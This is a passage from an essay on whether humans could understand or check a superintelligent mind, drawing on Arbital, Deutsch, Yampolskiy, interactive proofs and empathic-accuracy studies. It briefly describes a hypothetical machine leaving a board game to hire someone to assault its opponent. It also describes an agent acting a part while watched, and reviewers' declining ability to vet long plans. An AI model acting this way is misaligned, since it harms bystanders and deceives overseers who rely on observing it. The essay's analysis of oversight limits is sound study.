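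Vinge did not entirely abandon the stronger view. Three days later, according to the posts of Finney and colleagues, he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". People had coped with earlier technological horizons because the human mind is flexible, but he thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He added "or a goldfish" in brackets, with a smiley. He granted that people who became superhuman themselves might adapt easily, but he wondered how far they would still be the same people. A child contains everything that was in the early embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved past a horizon. Vinge brought up the goldfish again in a 2008 conversation with Orban, which suggests that he never gave up this intuition.

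The choice between the two animals makes a large difference. A chimpanzee recognises individual people, learns what they are likely to do and can often see what they are reaching for, but it will never follow a lecture on chemistry. If a superintelligence were to us as we are to chimpanzees, we would understand some of its actions but miss most of what mattered to it, including most of its reasons for what it did to us.

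### Knowing the result without the moves

Vinge's idea of a wall came from a problem he had writing fiction. He never wrote a planned sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, and when he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to work out what the superior character says and does, but someone who only wants to know how the story ends needs to know much less.

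*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), illustrates this difference with Deep Blue. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's exact moves, you could play as well as it did by making them. So its programmers, who were far weaker players, had to give up knowing its moves in advance. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

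You can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate the probability of each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about the next move for both players, but you are much more confident that Deep Blue will win.

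As a simplified case of how this can happen, suppose that on each of ten successive turns there are two plausible moves, one that keeps a winning position and one that gives it up. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a probability of ½. Deep Blue can tell, so it chooses correctly all ten times and wins. RandomBlue, which picks at random using your probabilities, has a (½)¹⁰ chance of choosing correctly every time, or about one in a thousand. Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on which move is better. The rules of chess already determine that, but you don't have the computing power to work it out.

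Surprising moves from the two players also warrant different reactions. If Deep Blue plays z when you expected x, it estimated that its prospects were better after z than after x or any other legal move. You might have overrated x. But z had to beat all the alternatives, so the likelier explanation is that z is better than you realised, which is a reason to expect the game to go worse for you. When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably made a bad one.

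Predicting an outcome from a machine's goal requires knowing the goal and having reason to think the machine's opponents are weaker. IBM's programmers knew Deep Blue's goal because they had programmed it. But if Deep Blue played an exact copy of itself, a spectator couldn't predict the winner from knowing that both were trying to win. People watching several superintelligences with conflicting aims might be equally unable to predict which would succeed.

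Observers can partly understand an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with pipes of hard metal, which would keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which carry electricity efficiently. We could conclude that an intelligent designer made it and wanted to move energy around, even if we had no idea what the energy was for. Observers can also guess that what an agent has brought about in the past was its goal, and expect more of the same. That guess would be wrong if the agent had been waiting for a better opportunity, or had been acting a part because someone was watching.

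### Plans we would not recognise

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. Superior intelligence is one possible cause, but the article notes that a program less competent than a human could also surprise us if it searched among options that people find hard to think about. Many anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things involve programs like this. Superior intelligence also does not always make an agent unforeseeable. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against an adult who knows the basic strategies, because the adult can play perfectly too.

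The simplicity of the game protects the adult only while the machine stays inside the game. Every board game takes place in the real world, which is far more complicated than the board. Arbital describes a machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent relies on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. She could see why running cold river water over the surfaces inside would help. But if you showed her a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it worked, she would have no reason to think it would cool anything.

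If you ran the air conditioner, she would feel the cold air and know at once that it worked, but not why. An explanation could begin with things she had already noticed. Wet skin feels cold in the wind because water takes up heat as it evaporates. Steam scalds because it gives that heat back when it turns to water again. The air conditioner uses a liquid that evaporates easily inside the house and takes up heat there. A pump then squeezes the vapour until it turns back into liquid outside, where it gives the heat up. She might need a few days and some demonstrations, but nothing in the explanation requires a better brain than hers.

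She failed to recognise the sketch, then, because she lacked facts that someone could give her. McGinn's closure is different, since he thought no teaching could give us the missing concept. Strong uncontainability shows that people may be unable to judge a plan when they have to decide, but it doesn't by itself show that the plan is beyond human understanding.

The examples differ in which kinds of understanding they leave intact:

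| Observer and case | Predict the outcome | Predict the actions | Recognise the plan when shown | Follow an explanation | Produce the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult facing a perfect player of noughts and crosses | Yes, a draw | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Club player facing Deep Blue | Yes, a loss | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Eleventh-century observer of the air-conditioner sketch | Only by trusting the designer | No | No | Yes, once she has the facts | No |

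No single level of intelligence separates what people can understand from what they can't in these cases. The eleventh-century observer may be cleverer than the engineer who drew the sketch. The club player struggles mostly because chess requires so much calculation, and her difficulties vary from one position to the next. Even in chess, she can fail to follow a move because the calculation is long or because the idea is strange, as people found when programs much stronger than Deep Blue appeared.

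Explanations are also a weaker remedy when the observer cannot check them. She learned about evaporation from the designer, who wanted to install the machine, but she could check his claim with a wet cloth. If she had no way to test his next claim, she would be back to trusting him, however clearly he explained it.

### More than one scale

Hanson objected to a single ranking of intelligence partly because researchers who study the mind had already replaced it with a picture of many separate abilities. Suppose there are only two abilities, and a person scores 5 on each. A machine that scores 9 on the first and 3 on the second is neither above nor below the person. Asking whether it has crossed the level at which minds become unintelligible makes no more sense than asking whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, fat one. We could expect trouble following its work in the first area,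 but we might spot its mistakes in the second more easily than it could.

This would explain why understanding might fail in patches. It also fits the kind of superhuman that Vinge came to find plausible, one with ordinary powers of reflection and extraordinary intuition. And it fits Arbital's example of a program that is less competent than we are but still hard to predict, because it searches in a different direction.

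But this argument is limited, because a superintelligence would score something like 50 and 80 on the two-ability scale, which would clearly make it the higher mind. A defender of the threshold view can also point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single rough ranking is meaningful. Machines might not share this pattern, but one that did would leave us few areas in which to catch up.

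Still, even a mind that is ahead of us in every subject can be further ahead in some than in others, and the threshold view needs a reason why our understanding should fail in all of them at once. If Hanson is right about why goldfish fail, the comparison with goldfish no longer provides one.

### Too little to be useful

Someone who accepts all of this may still find little comfort in the degrees view. Understanding can decline gradually and still end up very close to zero, and the kind that lasts longest may not be the kind we need. The club player knows that Deep Blue will beat her, but knowing this doesn't help her avoid it. If a machine's goals conflict with ours, the prediction that it will achieve them is correct but gives us little guidance beyond a reason not to build the machine. To stop a harmful plan, people have to recognise it in advance, and strong uncontainability means they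 can't.

A small decline in understanding of each step can also produce a steep decline in understanding of a long plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, a mistake about any of them could be disastrous, and reviewers judge each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Their chance of judging the whole plan correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a somewhat cleverer machine reduces their success on each step to 0.95, that chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. The reviewers would still understand nineteen steps in twenty and would notice no sudden change in how well they followed any one of them, but they would have almost no ability to vet whole plans.

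The assumptions in that calculation are harsh. Real plans often survive a misjudged step, and reviewers can ask for a simpler plan, try it on a small scale first, or divide the work among specialists, as Hanson would recommend. The numbers might improve a great deal, and experiments, including some on people of unequal ability, could help show by how much. Reviewers could also refuse every plan they didn't fully understand. That rule would protect them from some disasters, but it would also make them reject useful plans, just as an eleventh-century householder who followed it would have rejected the air conditioner.

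## What the theory of computation and logic shows

The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draw opposite conclusions from the theory of computation. Deutsch argues that people can grasp any explanation a superior mind could have, while Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would make some decisions no human could understand. Both rely on real mathematical results, but those results are not enough to prove either conclusion.

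### Deutsch's universality argument

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, set out the universality view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument starts from a discovery that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape by following a table of rules, such as "in state 3, on seeing a 1, write a 0, move one square right and go to state 7". Machines for different tasks need different tables, but Turing found a table for a universal machine, which can read any other machine's table off the tape and, with enough tape and time, carry out any computation that machine can.

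The argument has four steps:

1. Every physical system, including a brain or a superintelligence, does only what a universal computer could also compute.
2. People can run any program. The Deep Dish, a blog that reviewed the book, notes that this takes only a pencil, paper and enough time.
3. The ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and people have it. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers".
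4. A superior mind could therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and computers or paper can supply whatever we lack of either.

Deutsch regards the first step as a claim about physics. In *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024), he said that aliens from Alpha Centauri might have computers that are faster and have more memory than ours, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong.

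The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may lie beyond our brains, just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, machines can make up the difference. If we lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he likens believing that to believing in magic. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* finds Rees's view more scientific, because natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

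The second half of the dilemma needs more support. Chimpanzees can't grasp quantum theory, but that doesn't make it magical. Likewise, a superintelligence might have a good explanation that no human could grasp. Deutsch can rule this out only if the third step is true. Barnum (2012), in a review also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping", a description that fits this one.

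### Running a program without understanding it

The most obvious objection is that people don't live long enough to run long programs themselves. Someone who carried out one step every second, day and night for fifty years, would complete about 1.6 billion steps, which an ordinary computer gets through in about a second. Universality in the strict mathematical sense also requires unlimited memory, which neither people nor computers have. Deutsch can answer that we should let computers run the programs and extend their memory whenever we need to. But a person would still have to understand what the computer did, and she may be no more able to do that than before.

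Running a program is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. Deutsch rejects Searle's doubts about whether the brain is a computer, but his own examples support the distinction. He described to Naval a set of dominoes arranged so that their falling tests whether a number is prime. You could follow every collision and work out that a particular domino will never fall, yet still understand nothing about prime numbers. He also said that the mathematician David Hilbert went home from a lecture by Einstein and wrote down the equations of general relativity without understanding them.

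So the second step doesn't show that people can understand a superior mind's thoughts, even if they can execute them. The person and her notebook might plausibly understand the program together, as a scientist and her computer may understand the climate, if she directs the work and can say what the results mean. This is much less plausible if the notebook contains an entire superintelligence and she only carries out its steps.

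The third step is a weak analogy between computing and explaining. Mathematicians can define exactly what a universal computer has to do and prove that a given machine does it, but nobody has a comparable definition of explanation. Deutsch himself told Naval that we don't know how people create knowledge, which makes it hard to show that the ability comes only in a complete form. People don't even agree on when someone has an explanation. Deutsch thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense once we accept that there are many universes, but Scientific American points out that very few other physicists find that compelling, and asks whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody counts as one.

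The third step could still be true. People have learned a great deal of physics that evolution did not prepare them for, and Hanson's point that abstract thought separates us from goldfish fits Deutsch's picture. But the third step is a conjecture about human minds, and Turing's result provides little support for it. Turing's result does imply that, if Deutsch is right about physics, people with computers could reproduce every step a superintelligence takes, given a complete record and enough time.

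### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand an accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that systems range from fully comprehensible, such as a program for noughts and crosses, to fully incomprehensible.

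He illustrates the first claim with a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing every fact and weight would be accurate but useless. Cutting it to the two most important facts would make it readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

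Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the full model that produced them. But the strings that can't be shortened mostly have no pattern, and a good decision usually has one, because it serves a goal. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. In Yampolskiy's own example, a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Those moves and the replies to them might fill a page, however large the program is.

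His second claim relies partly on a comparison between kinds of automata, which are idealised computing machines. The simplest is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check, for rows of any length, that a run of opening brackets is followed by exactly as many closing brackets. An automaton with ten states, for example, must return to an earlier state by the tenth opening bracket. It then cannot distinguish between two different numbers of brackets, so it will give a wrong answer on some row. An automaton that can also keep a stack of symbols can do this task, but it fails at others that a more powerful machine can do. Yampolskiy suggests that superintelligences would stand to humans as the more powerful automata stand to the weaker ones.

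Mathematically, this compares idealised machines on inputs of unlimited length. People and superintelligences are both finite, so the theorems don't put them in different classes. Yampolskiy concedes that the two are in the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", though not in practice. He means that a machine able to hold a trillion items in short-term memory, where a person holds about seven, would look unlimited to us. That may be true, but it is a claim about scale, and people can keep track of far more than seven items by writing them in a notebook.

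An automaton can detect quite a lot about a pattern without recognising it completely. Even a weak one with only two states can track whether a row of brackets so far has an odd or even length, and so correctly reject every row of odd length.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument from a paper he published in 2015. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle (four pigeons can't occupy three holes without sharing), a human can't have a separate state for each state of a larger mind. He infers that humans can never *fully* understand such minds. Next to this argument, he quotes a separate remark by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who is sometimes wrongly credited with the argument itself. Hibbard assumed that the thoughts of superintelligent machines would be incomprehensible, and warned that we therefore couldn't work out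 the effect of conflicts between their interests and ours.

The pigeonhole argument proves that a smaller mind can't hold a distinct picture of every state of a larger one, but understanding something rarely requires that. A counter with a million digits has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, more than anyone could store separately, yet a child understands it on hearing that it adds one each time. People also know when a glass of water will boil, though it has far too many states to represent one by one. The argument would even rule out fully understanding a mind the same size as one's own, since picturing all its states would leave no room for thinking about anything else. So it gives no reason to expect a special barrier at the point where machines overtake us.

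A third argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms and rules includes basic arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved in that system. Yampolskiy matches an AI's decisions with statements about numbers and its explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the matching need not preserve meaning, which is a serious problem. We could match a robot's decision to turn left with Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but a proof of the conjecture wouldn't tell us why the robot turned left. Gödel's theorem also concerns statements that have no proof in a given system, not proofs that humans are too limited to follow.

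In a companion paper, *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) generalized the point about Deep Blue's moves into a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions. He assumes that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions is as smart as that mind, but a person who took a year to work out what a machine decided in a second would not be its equal. Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility and accepts that people may still predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance.

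### What Charlesworth proved

As further support, Yampolskiy cites a theorem that the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth first published in 2006 and explains in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The theorem concerns halting problems, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Important mathematical questions can take this form. For example, one can write a short program that searches for four whole numbers that would refute Fermat's Last Theorem and stops only if it finds them. Mathematicians took over 350 years to establish that this program never stops.

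Charlesworth proved a theorem about any agent A, such as a person, a research team or a team with its computers, and any software S that tries to solve halting problems and may sometimes get them wrong. Suppose that, for every halting problem, A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer and, if S gives an answer, what that answer is. Then A can find a halting problem that A solves and S does not, and can prove that S fails on it.

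The proof uses a program built to defy S, which we can call D. It runs S on the question of whether D itself stops, then does the opposite of whatever S answers:

- If S answers that D stops, D runs forever.
- If S answers that D runs forever, D stops.
- If S never answers, D keeps waiting and so runs forever.

Any answer S gives about D is therefore wrong. If S answers, A can prove what the answer is and that it is wrong, so A gives the opposite answer. If A instead proves that S makes no mistake about D, then S can't have answered, and A can conclude that D runs forever. Either way, A settles a question that S does not. This is the central idea of Charlesworth's formal version, which states the assumptions more carefully, partly to avoid paradoxes of self-reference.

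Charlesworth's theorem implies that if a superintelligent machine solves every halting problem that we can solve, then we can't prove, for every possible question, whether its answers are right. This limits how far we can check such a machine, and the proof doesn't require us to be infallible in general. Better computers don't remove the limit, because they become part of A, and S then has to match us and our computers together.

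But the same limit applies to an exact copy of ourselves, so superiority doesn't cause it. Charlesworth describes the theorem as restricting only an agent's ability to comprehend *itself* by deduction. Even to say that an agent can't "fully understand" itself, he has to assume further that fully understanding something physical requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He bases this assumption on remarks by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and takes no position on whether it is true. Yampolskiy adds that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself, which seems wrong as a general rule. A woman who has no idea how her brain works can still explain that she took an umbrella because the forecast was for rain.

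The theorem also allows A to prove that S is right about a particular question, or about millions of them. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine's design for one bridge is safe doesn't need to know whether every answer the machine could give is right.

### Short proofs and unreadable ones

Gödel's speed-up theorem, which he announced in 1936, gives the threshold view more support than his more often cited incompleteness theorem. It concerns the lengths of proofs in two systems, one of which can prove everything the other can and more. Some statements can be proved in both, but their shortest proofs are vastly longer in the weaker system. For any rule for computing one number from another, however fast its results grow, there are statements whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the number the rule gives when applied to the length of their proof in the stronger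 system.

A sentence that refers to its own proofs illustrates how this can happen. Let S now be a consistent system that includes arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. If G had a proof that short, the proof could be checked within S, so S would also prove that it exists. S would then prove both G and its negation. Since S is consistent, G has no such short proof and is therefore true. S does contain a longer proof of G, which goes through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none of them proves G. That proof would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. If "S is consistent" is added as an axiom, the argument in this paragraph becomes a proof of G short enough to print in a book.

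Such statements need not be artificial. The logician Harvey Friedman found one about sequences of branching diagrams that has a short proof in a strong system. But its shortest proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic has more symbols than the number written as a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

Similarly, a superintelligence might have an idea that lets it state its reason for a decision briefly, while any explanation in our own terms would be too long to read. This resembles Edward's example of the child who has every concept in the explanation of a chess game and still can't follow it. But the speed-up theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to learn the new idea. In the mathematical example, one extra axiom shortens an impossibly long proof to a paragraph. The theorem doesn't settle whether humans could learn every such idea. They would also have to decide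 whether to trust a new idea. Another of Gödel's theorems shows that S can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so readers would need a reason from outside S to accept the axiom.

### Checking what one could not work out

A weak checker can sometimes verify a claim that she could never have worked out, even when she doesn't trust whoever makes it. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her friend whether she did. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still can't see the difference or tell which ball is red.

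Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. They developed the idea in the 1980s, and in 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, proved that two classes of problems are identical, a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a checker who has little time and some random numbers. If the prover's claim is false, the checker will almost certainly catch it, whatever the prover does. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (at most some fixed power of the problem's size), even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

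A small calculation illustrates the main trick. A checker needs the total of 3xy + x + 2 over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1.

1. The prover claims that the total is 13. It also sends the formula 5x + 4, which it claims is the total over both values of y for any given x. The checker confirms that the formula gives 4 and 9 for x = 0 and x = 1, which add up to 13.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 7, for which 5x + 4 is 39. The prover must now justify 39. It sends 21y + 9, which gives 9 and 30 for y = 0 and y = 1, and these add up to 39.
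3. She picks a random value for y, say 5, for which 21y + 9 is 114. She then puts x = 7 and y = 5 into the original formula herself and also gets 114.

If the prover had falsely claimed a total of 14, it would have had to send a different formula in the first round, such as 6x + 4. The lines 5x + 4 and 6x + 4 cross only once, so the two formulas will almost certainly give different values at a random x. At x = 7 the false formula gives 46, which the prover has to defend in the next round. At the end, the checker computes a value herself and finds that the prover's claim is false.

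With two variables, she could have added up the four values herself. With a hundred variables there would be about 10³⁰ values, but the exchange would take only a hundred rounds. If each variable appears only to the first power and she picks from a billion numbers each time (using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime), the chance that she accepts a false claim is at most one in ten million.

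Shamir's result covers questions such as who would win from a given position in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A superintelligence could convince a person that White wins with best play, even on a board too large for her ever to analyse. She would have followed every check, but she would not know a winning strategy or why White wins. Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, gives mathematicians similar assurance about machine-written proofs published in 2026.

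People overseeing a powerful machine could still benefit from being convinced that a claim is true without understanding why. But the method works only for claims stated with mathematical precision, and "this plan is good for us" isn't one of them. It also requires that the prover can't predict the checker's random numbers.

### How small failures add up

Most explanations are too informal for these methods, so people have to read them step by step. As in the earlier calculation about reviewing a plan, a reader with a 0.99 chance of following each step has a 37 per cent chance of following all of a 100-step argument. For a 1,000-step argument, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

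| Chance of following each step | Chance of following all 100 steps | Chance of following all 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Readers in the third row follow 990 of the 1,000 steps on average, but almost none of them get through the whole argument, compared with 90 per cent in the first row. A test that recorded only whether readers got through the whole argument would make it look as if the argument had crossed a threshold of intelligibility between the two rows.

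Rereading can greatly improve a reader's chance of following every step. Suppose she reads each step twice, her failures on the two readings are independent, and she needs to follow the step only once. Her chance of failing on a step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and her chance of following all 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 per cent to 90 per cent.

This works because her failures are lapses of attention. Suppose instead that about half of them come from steps she could never follow, so each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of being one of these. However often she rereads, her chance of following all 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For 100 steps the limit is 61 per cent.

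Splitting the work among ten people, each of whom reads 100 steps, doesn't help by itself. Somebody still has to follow each of the 1,000 steps, so if each reader is as good as the first, the chance that they all succeed is still 0.004 per cent. Splitting helps when the readers are specialists who find their own parts easier. If they follow each step with probability 0.9999, the team succeeds 90 per cent of the time, though each member has to trust the others about the parts she hasn't read. The readers could also ask the machine to break a difficult step into ten simpler ones, but this helps only if their chance of failing at each simpler step is less than about a tenth of their chance of failing at the original.

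All the figures in the table assume that failures on different steps are independent. Real failures probably cluster, because several steps may depend on the same idea. In an extreme case, a reader follows every step if she has one particular idea and none if she lacks it, and she has a 99 per cent chance of having it. Her chance of following any given step is still 99 per cent, but her chance of following the whole 1,000-step argument is now also 99 per cent.

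Clustering makes a long argument easier to get through, but it makes rereading and extra reviewers less useful. A reader who lacks the necessary idea on a first reading will probably still lack it on a second, and reviewers with the same training may all get stuck in the same place.

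## Experiments on how well people understand one another

On the degrees view, understanding declines from the level we reach with other humans, so it matters how high that level is. If one person can't say what another is thinking, even though they have the same kind of brain and usually a common language, then being unable to say what a machine is thinking doesn't show that the machine has passed a threshold. Since about 1990, psychologists have measured how well people can tell what others are thinking. The scores are low, although the tests require more than people usually need in a conversation.

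### Guessing what someone was thinking

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed the most common test of empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's guess at another's thoughts and feelings matches what that other person reports. It has four stages:

1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they distinctly remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
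3. Each watches it again. This time the recording stops where the *other* person reported something, and the viewer writes down a guess.
4. Independent raters compare each guess with the report. In many studies they give 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content. The final score is the percentage of possible points that the viewer earned.

In another version, people who were not in the conversation watch the recording and guess, which lets researchers test hundreds of people on the same material.

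In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers score about 20 per cent on average and close friends about 30 per cent. Married couples score about the same as close friends or slightly higher. Someone who knows only the general theme of a conversation and relies on stereotypes scores about 5 per cent. Ickes saw an apparent upper limit near 60 per cent, and nobody reached even the high 70s.

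These percentages are shares of the possible points, not of the thoughts guessed correctly. Someone who gets one of ten thoughts essentially right, two roughly right and seven wrong scores 4 points out of 20, or 20 per cent. The percentages vary with the people and the recordings. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20 per cent when guessing their own partners' thoughts, no better than Ickes's strangers.

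Friends seem to understand each other better because of what they know about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study in which Linda Stinson and Ickes found that male friends read each other's thoughts better than male strangers did. Neither similar personalities nor livelier conversation explained the difference.

Ickes offered Bye two explanations for the upper limit. The first was that people don't say everything on their minds, so observers have to work from incomplete clues. He also suspected that evolution had limited the ability, because someone who felt everyone else's needs perfectly might give away resources that their own children needed. He admitted that he didn't know how to test this. The first explanation is enough to account for a limit well below 100 per cent, and it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

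### Words, voices and faces

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, tested the common belief that body language reveals what someone really thinks. They used recordings of students arguing about which films had been the most influential. Other students guessed at 16 of the speakers' thoughts and feelings, such as "Why am I doing this?" and "bored", scoring up to 2 points for each. Some watched the full video, while others had only the sound, a transcript or the video without sound. The table gives the results for students asked to infer both thoughts and feelings. The last row is a baseline made by shuffling some people's answers so that the guesses no longer matched the right moments.

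| What the guessers had | Average score out of 32 | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video with sound | 9.06 | 28 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 19 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 13 |
| Shuffled answers | 1.89 | 6 |

Removing the picture made almost no difference, whereas removing the sound cut the score by more than half. Tone of voice also helped, since people who heard the words did better than people who read them. Each group had only 13 to 24 people, and the gap between the transcript and the silent video could be due to chance. But Hall and Schmid Mast note that an earlier study by Gesn and Ickes, using different recordings, also found that words mattered most.

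Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, measured how much people relied on a speaker's words when guessing his thoughts. They asked 326 White American students to infer what men from the Middle East were thinking during filmed interviews. The students' average accuracy was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men seldom said what they were thinking. One man was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself", but told the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself. Students whose guesses stayed closer to the men's spoken words were more accurate. Staying close to the words helped most when a man was saying roughly what he thought, but it helped a little even when he wasn't.

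Hodges and Kezer had expected stereotypes to mislead the students, but more stereotypical guesses were more accurate. They suspect this was because the students' stereotypes were milder than they had assumed. In their review *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025) find good support for three predictors of accuracy: knowing the person, using the person's words, and having correct general knowledge about people of that kind.

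In one example from the review, an American schoolgirl labelled the point ¾ on a number line as ⅞. Her teacher could work out the girl's reasoning from this single wrong answer because the teacher knew that children often count all the marks on the line instead of measuring from zero. Nobody has such general knowledge about a new kind of mind when it first appears, though people could collect it.

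People get much of the information they use to understand one another from words, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a machine that has no face. But words help because what speakers say is usually related to what they think, and a machine's words would be less useful if they had little to do with what it was computing.

### What a low score leaves out

Zaki et al. (2011) call people "consummate experts" at reading the inner states that guide other people's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 20 per cent. The disagreement is partly about what people need to know. A waiter who sees a customer look round and raise a hand infers that she wants something, and he is nearly always right. He can predict what she will do next, but he would probably fail Ickes's test, because she may be thinking about her sister's divorce at the time.

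In Ickes's method, people try to reconstruct a particular thought without being told it. Of the five kinds of understanding, this is closest to producing the reasoning oneself. Viewers don't have to predict an action, judge a plan or follow an explanation, so a low score is weak evidence about those abilities, and two colleagues who scored 20 per cent on each other could still build a bridge together.

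The test may not even measure a stable skill. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, found only weak evidence that some people are better at it than others regardless of whom they are reading. In a rival method, observers move a slider to track how positive or negative a speaker feels. In one study that used both, people's scores on the two were unrelated. These findings fit Hanson's doubt about a single ranking of minds, since even among humans there may be no general ability to understand others.

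Motivation also affects scores. Ickes told Bye that men did worse than women in some studies, but the difference disappeared when researchers paid them for accuracy. Hodges and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became worse at reading their partners when the partners were discussing how attractive others were, perhaps because they didn't want to know what their partners thought. An engineer whose career depends on a machine being safe might have a similar reason to misread it.

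### Imagining and asking

People often advise one another to imagine someone else's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether this helps people judge others more accurately. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, spotting fake smiles, detecting lies and predicting which films or activities a partner would like. In each experiment, only some participants were told to put themselves in the other person's place. About 68 per cent of people who read descriptions of the tests expected this instruction to help.

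Across all 25 experiments, people who imagined the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Imagining it tended to make them rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no better. Eyal and colleagues mention an older study of married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partners agreed with them about everything. That assumption works for spouses because they tend to be alike, but it would be a poor guide to a mind unlike ours.

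In the last experiment, the researchers compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked, and some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. The rest had five minutes to ask their partner about all or half of the statements.

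| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they believed were exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all of them | 8.60 | 14.80 |

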